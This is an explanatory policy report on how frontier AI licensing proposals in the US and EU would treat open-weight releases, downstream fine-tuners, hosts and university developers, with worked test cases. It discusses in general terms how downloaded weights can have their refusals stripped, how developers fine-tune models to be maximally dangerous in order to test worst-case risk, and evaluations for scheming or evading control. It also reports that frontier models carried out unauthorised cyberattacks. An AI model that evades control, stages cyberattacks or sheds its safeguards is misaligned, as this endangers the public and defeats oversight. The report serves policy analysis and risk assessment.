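# How frontier AI licensing designs treat open-weight releases and academic developers

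## What is a frontier AI licence, and where do open weights and universities fit?

A frontier AI licence is government permission to build or release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Doing either without a licence would be illegal, and the regulator could attach conditions to the licence or revoke it. Air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking are already regulated in roughly this way, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by twenty-four researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Supporters of licensing worry that a future model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, cause catastrophic damage through cyberattacks, or evade human control.

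Licensing is simplest when a company keeps a model on its own servers and sells access to it, because the regulator knows who is responsible and the company can switch the model off. It is harder when the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. It is also harder, for different reasons, when the developer is a university group or small nonprofit with no product or compliance department.

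### Licence, registration, audit and copyright

A regulatory licence is distinctive because the activity stays unlawful until the government agrees to it. Registration is a lighter duty, under which the developer tells the government that it exists, or that it is training a certain kind of model, and then carries on. Under an audit duty, an outside examiner checks the developer against a set of standards. A bad report may bring penalties, but the developer does not need the examiner's consent to keep working. Anderljung and colleagues also make this distinction, treating registration, reporting and audits mainly as ways for a regulator to see what developers are doing.

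American states have so far imposed lighter duties, which developers can meet without waiting for permission. Tam's survey of the new rules, *United States*, describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

A scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it is a licence, though. The US Federal Select Agent Program makes most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins "register" with the government, but registration brings handling rules, security risk assessments and inspections, and Anderljung and colleagues cite the program as a precedent for licensing. A compulsory review before release is a licence if release depends on the outcome, but only a testing duty if the developer may release the model whatever the reviewers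 conclude. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, comes close to a licence because deployment would generally depend on carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An emergency power to halt a model differs from both, because the developer acts lawfully until an official uses the power.

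The licence attached to a downloaded model is a set of terms from the owner of the rights, such as the Responsible AI License, which restricts what people may use a model for. It is separate from a regulatory licence, which the state grants. A model could therefore carry very generous copyright terms and still be illegal to publish, if the law required a regulatory licence and the developer never got one.

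### Compute, weights and what "open" means

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The laws and bills at issue mostly concern training runs above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, so it is attractive as a basis for a compute threshold, the amount above which legal duties apply. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking first at models trained with more compute than perhaps any earlier model, and cited an estimate that 10^26 FLOP would meet that test. They also warned that good data and new algorithms can produce state-of-the-art performance too, so compute should not be the only test for long.

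Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material to change what it does well or what it refuses to do. Creating the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and running a model costs far less, so many more people could misuse a published frontier model than could build their own. The cost of hardware still limits this somewhat, as Anderljung and colleagues noted that consumer machines could seldom run the frontier models of the day.

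People use "open" to describe quite different levels of access to a model. At the closed end, users reach the model only through a chatbot or an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's machines. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. A developer can also give vetted outsiders, such as academic researchers, deeper access without handing over the weights, which is known as structured access. A more open approach is to send the weights to approved applicants. Meta did this with its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. Other developers publish the weights for everyone, with or without restrictions on use. At the most open end, the developer also publishes the training code and data.

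Even this range is a simplification. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the people involved, and argue that each has its own spectrum of openness. They fault policymakers, including the drafters of the EU's AI Act, for treating openness as a single feature. Their description seems right, but the weights matter most for a licence because the developer cannot recall them once they are public. Someone with only the code and data would still have to pay for the computing power to train the model again.

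Open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier that a frontier licence could cover them. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average.

### Development and deployment

Anderljung and colleagues gave an early systematic account of when a developer might need permission, distinguishing between developing a model and deploying it. Later proposals still divide along the same line.

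Under a deployment licence, a developer would need permission before making a new frontier model widely available, much as a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. It would get and keep that permission by showing that it complied with safety standards. In the white paper, broad deployment includes open release as well as chatbots and APIs, and most of the later bills define "deploy" similarly widely, so a deployment licence would cover publishing weights. If the regulator withdrew permission for a hosted model, the company would turn it off, but downloaded copies of a published model would keep working, so for open weights the decision that matters is the one made before release.

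A development licence would apply earlier, to the training itself. Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons why permission at release might come too late. Thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before the developer deploys it. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers well before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be intended for release, because the developer wants to use them to produce inventions or other intellectual property. Conditions on a development licence could include security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

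Other industries seldom require approval at the development stage. The white paper's examples of exceptions are the Select Agent Program and experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them. The aircraft case is relevant to universities because it shows that regulators do not always exempt an activity just because it is research. A university that trained a very large model for study and never released it would need a development licence but not a deployment licence.

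Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies and support to limit compliance costs for smaller organisations, and they worried that regulation could burden AI safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they did not think the systems of 2023 met that test. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and their paper carries a notice that not every author endorses every claim. The evidence has changed since then, and frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It is harder to judge whether lighter rules would be inadequate, because the United States has barely tried them.

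### Developer, model or computing power

A licensing scheme must also specify what it licenses. Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote that one could license either the activity or the entity. The choice has become more important in later designs, and it now helps to distinguish between licensing the developer, the model, and the computing power.

Banking is a familiar example of licensing an organisation. A European bank needs authorisation to operate, which a supervisor can revoke, but it does not need permission each time it opens an account. Entity-based licensing would treat AI developers the same way, usually selecting them by their revenue or their spending on AI. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft federal bill selects companies on roughly that basis, although the bill contains no licence and the government could block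 a model only through a court.

Model-based licensing works more like drug approval. Each new model needs its own permission, usually after a review before release, and the developer's size or wealth need not matter. Compute-based licensing applies to the large training run or to the data centre that hosts it. If it applies to the data centre, the operator might need the licence even when someone else is training the model there.

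Compute can play a part in all of these designs. Lawmakers use compute thresholds to decide which developers or models a rule covers, but such a rule is still entity-based or model-based. A rule is compute-based when the training run or data centre itself needs permission.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. In June, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator, but a clause quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive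 Order* bars reading the order as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers developing, publishing and distributing models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress can still legislate. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but AP found no consensus on what a law should contain. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's governor has recommended much stronger state powers, none of which is law yet.

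All of this concerns the United States, and other countries may have a licence. Whether they do depends partly on the definition, since a requirement to file documents with a regulator before launch amounts to a licence if officials can refuse the filing.

The main federal proposals are the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers most of them, but the list is still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democratic co-author is reworking the FRONTIER Act. Two unrelated proposals are called the SAFE AI Act. One is part of Senator Mark Warner's framework of July 2026, and the other exists only as an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs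 announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act looks closest to a true licence. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a pause on advanced development until a new agency has rules and a review process in place, but does not mention a licence.

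### Three test cases

Three invented developers make it easier to compare the designs.

| Case | Who it is | Money | Training compute | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Company | Spent $2 billion on AI and earned $300 million, over three years | 3×10^26 FLOP | The weights of its model |
| B | University consortium | No revenue; trains on a public supercomputer | 1.5×10^26 FLOP | The model it trained |
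| C | Nonprofit laboratory | Budget of $5 million | 10^23 FLOP, spent fine-tuning A's model | Its modified version of A's model |

Spread evenly over the years, Company A's figures come to about $667 million of spending and $100 million of revenue a year, so a law on developers might or might not cover it, depending on whether the law counts spending or revenue and over what period. Its model clearly exceeds a compute threshold of 10^26, at three times that level.

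Consortium B also trains above 10^26 FLOP but has no revenue. A rule based on revenue would not cover it, and a rule based on compute would treat it much like A unless the law had an academic exemption, a clause that lightens or removes duties for universities or research. It is also unclear who would apply for the licence: the consortium, one of its member universities, or the public body that runs the supercomputer.

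Nonprofit C is a downstream modifier, meaning it changes a model that another developer released. This can cost very little. In March 2023, Stanford University researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on sample outputs from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Later research suggested that models made this way fall short of the larger models they imitate. The Stanford model went offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and documentation needed to reproduce it stayed on GitHub. C's own compute is one three-thousandth of A's. If a law counts only C's compute, C falls a hundred times below even a 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the law adds A's compute, the total is 3.001×10^26 FLOP, and C has released a frontier model under that law despite its $5 million budget.

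## Who is answerable once anyone can run the model?

Nonprofit C is only one of the parties that can get Company A's weights. A website stores the files for download. A cloud company runs the model and charges for each request. A software firm builds the model into a hospital product, and a nurse types questions into it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a think-tank paper in favour of more open releases, gives real examples of hosts: large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, and users who run models on their own hardware.

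Whether any of them has legal duties to the government depends mostly on how a law defines "developer" and "deploy". The EU's AI Act calls an organisation a "deployer" if it uses an AI system in its own work. The hospital is therefore a deployer in Europe, even though it has not deployed a model in the American sense, which means making it available to others.

### When publishing counts as deploying

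The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) has the plainest wording on open weights. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model by releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and the definition expressly includes open-source releases. Company A would therefore have to evaluate its model and notify a new office in the Commerce Department before publishing the weights, and the office could prohibit the release.

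The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, reaches the same result without mentioning open source. It defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People who download weights can do all of these, so publishing weights is clearly deployment. A would have to publish a transparency report on the model by the day of release but would not need anyone's approval.

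The two bills differ when A shares its weights privately, for example with a university that wants to test the model for dangerous capabilities. Under S.5616 this looks like deployment, because the weights have left A's custody. The FRONTIER Act excludes access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model", so A could send the weights without a report. That exclusion would be difficult to extend to a public download page, even one labelled "for research", since A could hardly know each downloader's purpose.

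A company might also sell access to a model for a year and then publish the weights. The FRONTIER Act covers this with the term "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include releasing weights, enabling a new fine-tuning capability and adding a feature. The release would then require a new transparency report even if the model had not changed. The definition does not specify who decides whether a change calls for an assessment. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the criteria.

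A's duties under the FRONTIER Act would continue after publication. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its models within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. Such incidents include large-scale harm to which the developer's deployment materially contributed, so A would arguably have to report an attack carried out with a downloaded copy if it heard about the attack. They also include "unauthorized" modification of the weights. On a literal reading, if A's copyright terms forbade users to remove the model's safeguards, A might have to report every removal it learned of.

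### When a modifier becomes a developer

S.5616 has the broadest rule for anyone in C's position. Anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model is its developer, and a covered model is, roughly, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and accessible to users in the United States. A's model qualifies, so C becomes a developer as soon as C fine-tunes it. The bill has no minimum amount of fine-tuning and no exception for small organisations. C would have to follow federal standards for adversarial testing and for protecting the weights, even though A has already published the original weights. C would also need to evaluate its own version and notify the government before publishing it. C could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to comply, and knowingly releasing a model after the government had prohibited it could bring up to ten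 years in prison.

The rule also applies to people who never publish anything. The Senate bill counts individuals as well as organisations as developers, and its testing and security duties apply whether or not they deploy a model. A student who spent an evening fine-tuning A's model on a rented machine would be a developer under the bill. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since the bill also records the view that new requirements should not keep new entrants out.

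The FRONTIER Act is much less clear about C. A frontier model is trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If "the developer" can be C, A's compute counts towards C's total and C has a frontier model. If the words refer only to a company that keeps training its own model, their purpose is to stop A from splitting one large run into several stages below the threshold, and only the small amount of compute C used itself counts towards C's total.

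The definition of a frontier developer does not settle this. It covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using the required amount of compute. In a sense, C trained the model it published, but A supplied nearly all the compute. SB 53, the California transparency law, has an almost identical sentence about adding up compute, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount, wording that the House drafters left out. C has used far less than that, so it is probably outside the California law.

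The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) points slightly towards covering C. It describes the total as the original run and any subsequent substantial modification, without the words about who applies it. The summary is not law, though, and its use of "substantial modification" is puzzling. The bill defines that term as a change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, which has nothing to do with compute, and the definition applies only to something that is already a frontier model.

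The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold to leave out developers who pose no catastrophic risk. But if regulators did add A's compute to C's, C's total would always be higher than A's, so any threshold high enough to exclude C would also exclude A.

C's duties would be lighter than under S.5616. It would have to publish a transparency report with basic facts about its version, report critical incidents and avoid knowingly false statements. The bill's further duties for large developers would not apply, because C's budget is far too small. The maximum penalty is still $1 million per day of violation, so five days at that rate would use up C's entire $5 million.

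Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies a model becomes a "provider", the AI Act's term for the party responsible for a model, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the line is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model that presents systemic risk. A modifier above the line has to document only its own changes. If the original model presented systemic risk, the modifier also has to evaluate the new version and reduce its risks. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

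The threshold is one third of A's compute, or 10^26 FLOP, and C has used a thousandth of that. C would be well below the threshold even if it did not know A's figure, so it takes on no duties as a model provider. Someone could use 9×10^25 FLOP to modify A's model without becoming its provider, although the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP presents systemic risk. Several modifiers could also work on the model in turn, each using 30% of A's original compute. After four of them, the added compute would exceed A's own run, though none of them would have crossed the threshold individually.

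California's legislature had set a fixed threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. A modifier became a developer if it fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Fine-tuning below that threshold produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. Under these rules, C would have had no duties, while A would have had to consider before release what organisations like C might do.

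The table applies each rule to C and to a larger modifier that spends 5×10^25 FLOP on A's model.

| Rule | What makes a modifier answerable | Nonprofit C (10^23 FLOP) | Larger modifier (5×10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 (lapsed) | Any fine-tuning of a covered model | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Having trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, perhaps counting A's compute | Unclear | Unclear |
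| California SB 53 (in force) | Having used more than 10^26 FLOP | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU guidelines (in use) | More than a third of the original compute | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3×10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | Not covered; A answers for C's version | Covered if the work cost over $10 million |

The FRONTIER Act's row may change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the revision, as summarized, stricter state laws would survive, whereas the July text barred states from adding their own obligations for developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident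 reporting and set rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte has not signed on. Neither account mentions a change to the definitions. If those stay the same, a state could still write a clearer rule for modifiers, as long as it was stricter than the federal one.

Two other proposals could cover C. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again after "substantial modifications". The second requirement fits a developer updating its own model, but it could also fit C. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is so far only a framework, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework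 does not define "AI company". Firms worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority, so C's size would not exempt it.

### Hosts and users

A host that runs an unmodified copy of A's model has almost no duties under either bill. S.5616 defines deployment as an act of the developer, so a company that only serves the model to customers does not deploy it. The bill would still require companies that rent out general-purpose computing to identify foreign customers and record where they use the service, and owners of very large data centres to report those facilities. These duties would cover Amazon's cloud business, but probably not a specialist that sells only access to ready-made models, because its customers cannot run software of their own choosing. It is less clear who the developer is when a host sells fine-tuning as a service, because the customer supplies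 the data and starts the job, but the host runs the training.

The FRONTIER Act requires the transparency report from "the frontier developer of such model", so again the host has no duty to report. The bill's emergency powers are also directed at developers. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. If A's published model turned out to be dangerous, the Secretary could issue an order to A, but apparently not to the cloud companies running it.

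The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to regulating hosts. It would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, report incidents within 15 days and obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This test suits a company that runs its own model but works poorly for a model with many hosts. If ten companies each earned $100 million a year from A's model, neither they nor C would meet the revenue test, even though the model brought in $1 billion in total.

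Websites that only store and distribute weights have the fewest duties. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider. But if the developer clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may use the model, a European firm that built it into a product and sold it there would become the provider of the model itself, so the terms of a copyright licence can determine who answers to the regulator.

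None of these bills places duties on the software firm or the nurse simply for using the model. Both remain subject to ordinary law, such as the law on negligence, medical devices and fraud. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July FRONTIER Act preserves state rules on deployers and users, and it seems to use "deployers" in roughly the European sense. A state could therefore regulate how hospitals use A's model even under the original version of the bill.

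### Who should carry the duty?

Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2026) that rules binding only the original developer may fail, because modifiers like C can make a model more capable or remove its safety features. But there are many modifiers, they differ widely, and their number is growing quickly, so rules for all of them would be hard to enforce and could discourage harmless work. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. They think direct duties may also be justified for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and they discuss milder options such as voluntary guidance and clearer rules on when a modifier must pay for harm.

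The case for keeping the duty on A is fairly strong. A is a single company with money and expert staff, and it alone decided to publish. Before release, it can test how cheap modifications change the model. In 2024 critics of SB 1047, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objected that it would make original developers answer for other people's misuse and so discourage them from publishing. This is a good objection to holding A liable for everything anyone does with its model, but a weaker one to requiring A to test obvious modifications, such as stripping out the model's refusals. However, if C trained the model on unpublished laboratory data about a pathogen, A could not reasonably have foreseen the result, and it would be better to hold C responsible.

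C also knows what it changed and why, which is a reason to put some duties on modifiers, but it is hard to choose which modifiers to cover. S.5616 covers everyone who fine-tunes, and fine-tuning is cheap enough that no agency could review every case. Compute thresholds leave out nearly all modifiers, but compute is a poor measure of risk. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than teaching it a new language, yet only removing refusals makes the model easier to misuse. The EU rule would miss the removal of refusals, and it would cover the language training if that were large enough. A law could instead apply to particular acts, such as deliberately removing safeguards or training a covered model on dangerous biological data. Such a law would match the risk better, but officials would find these acts harder to detect than a large training run and would have to judge what the modifier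 intended.

Hosts are easier to find than modifiers and, unlike A or C, can stop serving the model to their customers. That would not affect people who run it on their own machines. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If so, small hosts have little money to spare for safety reviews, and a duty to review every model they offer could lead them to drop most of them. A duty to stop serving a model after an official has found it dangerous would cost them much less.

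S.5616 does not contain even that duty. It forbids anyone to "deploy" a prohibited model, but under the bill only a developer can deploy, so a host that obtained a stolen copy could apparently serve it without breaking the prohibition. Congress could close the gap by extending "deploy" to cover anyone's actions, but that would also cover everyone who passed on a copy of the file. A separate duty for companies that run models for customers would avoid that problem.

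## Which licence conditions can still be met after weights are published?

Regulators attach conditions to a licence to keep some control after granting it. For a model on a company's own servers, a regulator might require a risk assessment before release, protection of the weights against theft, monitoring of use, checks on customers, incident reports and updates to safeguards. It might also require the company to suspend or recall the model on request. Suppose Company A accepts all these conditions, then publishes the model's weights while also selling access through its own service.

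| Condition | Can Company A meet it? |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, if A finishes it before release |
| Weight security | Only before release |
| Use monitoring | Only on A's own service |
| Customer checks | Only on A's own service, or on first recipients if A restricts downloads |
| Incident reporting | Yes, for incidents A hears about |
| Safeguard updates | A can publish an update but cannot make anyone install it |
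| Suspension | Only on A's own service |
| Recall | No |

A can assess its model before release as carefully as any closed developer. But the assessment covers only the file A publishes, and other people will run altered versions of it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation point out that a model that passed its evaluation can have many derivatives that would have failed, and nobody has to check those before using them. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a regulator deciding whether to license publication should judge the model as if it had none. A could repeat its assessment a year later with better tests, but if the results were bad, it could do little except warn people.

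Weight security stops mattering for a model once its weights are public. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to have a security plan, but only for "nonpublic model weights". This creates a slightly perverse incentive to publish a model, because doing so would end an expensive duty to guard it.

Monitoring and customer checks both depend on requests passing through the developer's machines. A closed developer can notice that a customer keeps asking about pathogens, investigate, and close the account. An open-weight developer can't, because downloaded copies send nothing back. It could verify people's identities before they download the weights, but that check covers only the first recipient, and the LLaMA weights spread within a week in 2023 despite a similar arrangement. Terms of use are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary*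 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms prohibited it. Companies that host an open-weight model could monitor their own customers, but the licence condition would then have to bind those companies instead of the developer.

A developer that has published its weights can comply with an incident-reporting condition and still report very little. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but both deadlines start only once the developer learns of the incident. The developer's logs would often reveal a problem with a hosted model, but it would mostly depend on the news to learn of one with a downloaded model. The bill also lets members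 of the public report incidents confidentially, which could matter more for open models, since a hospital or security researcher may see the harm long before the developer does. However, the Under Secretary of Commerce must review every developer's report and only "may" review the public's.

Safeguard updates work for cooperative users. Many people would switch to a corrected version, especially if it was also a better model, but someone who wanted the flaw would keep the old file. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows for the difficulty of monitoring open weights after release. It encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warning downstream users about risks. A licence could adapt its conditions in the same way, though warning users is a much weaker control than being able to stop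 them.

### Two shutdown powers

Two bills introduced in July 2026 would let the federal government order a company to shut down a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary's provisional emergency orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

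The orders bind only the developer. If A's published model turned out to be dangerous, the Secretary could make A close its service and, since publishing counts as deploying, presumably take down its download page. That would slow the model's spread a little but would not affect copies already downloaded.

The order might also be awkward to end. The Secretary must rescind it once the developer meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed. A company with a hosted model can fix the problem and resume operating, but if the model is open, the risk could continue in copies that A does not control. The Secretary might then have to keep renewing an order against a company that had already done everything it could.

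The power would be more useful before publication, if the Secretary knew a release was coming. A's transparency report would not help much, because A could publish it on the day of release. But A has earned more than $50 million and spent more than $1 billion on AI in three years, which makes it a "large frontier developer" under the July text, so it would have to send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. If A used the model internally for a while before publishing it, officials might get some warning.

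The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was written for hosted models. Its definitions require a company to meet cost and revenue tests, operate the system, and offer it to others through an interface, hosted service or similar mechanism. A company that only published weights would probably not operate and offer the system in this way. Company A also sells access, but its revenue of $300 million over three years is far below the required $500 million a year.

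The harder case is a company that earns, say, $600 million a year from hosting a model and also publishes the weights. The bill would require it to keep the technical ability to stop the system running, cut off users and shut it down. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for a model that other people run on their own machines, so the bill would effectively forbid the highest-earning companies from publishing their best models. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the company only needs to be able to shut down the copy it operates. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider how developers make weights available, but only when it updates the definitions of who and what the law covers. A company that receives an emergency order must notify users "to the extent practicable", which suggests the drafters expected that some users could not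 be reached.

Even on the narrower reading, an emergency order could affect the wrong people. The department can issue one after it determines that a "covered incident" has happened, which includes unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. If criminals caused that much damage with a downloaded copy, and the department decided that this qualified, it could order the company to close its hosted service. Paying customers would lose access, but the criminals would still have their copy. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January.

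### Testing for the worst case

Since neither power can bring a published model back, a regulator would have to rely heavily on the assessment before release. Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide because they often measure how reliably the released version refuses harmful requests. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, it trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible and then tested the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

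OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could modify gpt-oss but not build an equivalent model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither. They compared these with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its internal safety framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

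The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks often leave out, but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest open model, though on most tests an existing open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

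The cybersecurity results were weaker. The extra training raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model the team tried, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High, and OpenAI released the original model.

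This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it has several weaknesses as a basis for a licence. OpenAI was judging its own release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get further. They did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, though this at least errs on the side of caution. A more basic problem is that the test used the methods available in 2025, and attackers can apply later methods to the same weights.

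Comparing a release with other open models measures its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. This is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, each can truthfully say that it added very little, yet the best open model has gained twenty points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. A regulator could do so by setting a fixed capability level above which no one may publish a model, whatever is already available.

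The 2026 release of Inkling followed a similar procedure. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and made versions of the model that complied with harmful requests. The outside testers covered general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, biological and cyber capabilities, and signs that the model might scheme or evade control. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Outside testing is better than a company checking itself, but the essay gives conclusions without scores, and Willison (2026) found in his blog post *Inkling* that the model's documentation was much shorter than he expects from American labs. The conclusion is also almost entirely about marginal risk. Thinking Machines supports it partly by observing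 that defenders already face open models at or above Inkling's level, and the same reasoning could justify a series of releases whose small increases in risk add up.

In the year between the two releases, closed models became far better at hacking. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The failures of gpt-oss in simulated networks are therefore weak evidence about what the next open-weight model could do.

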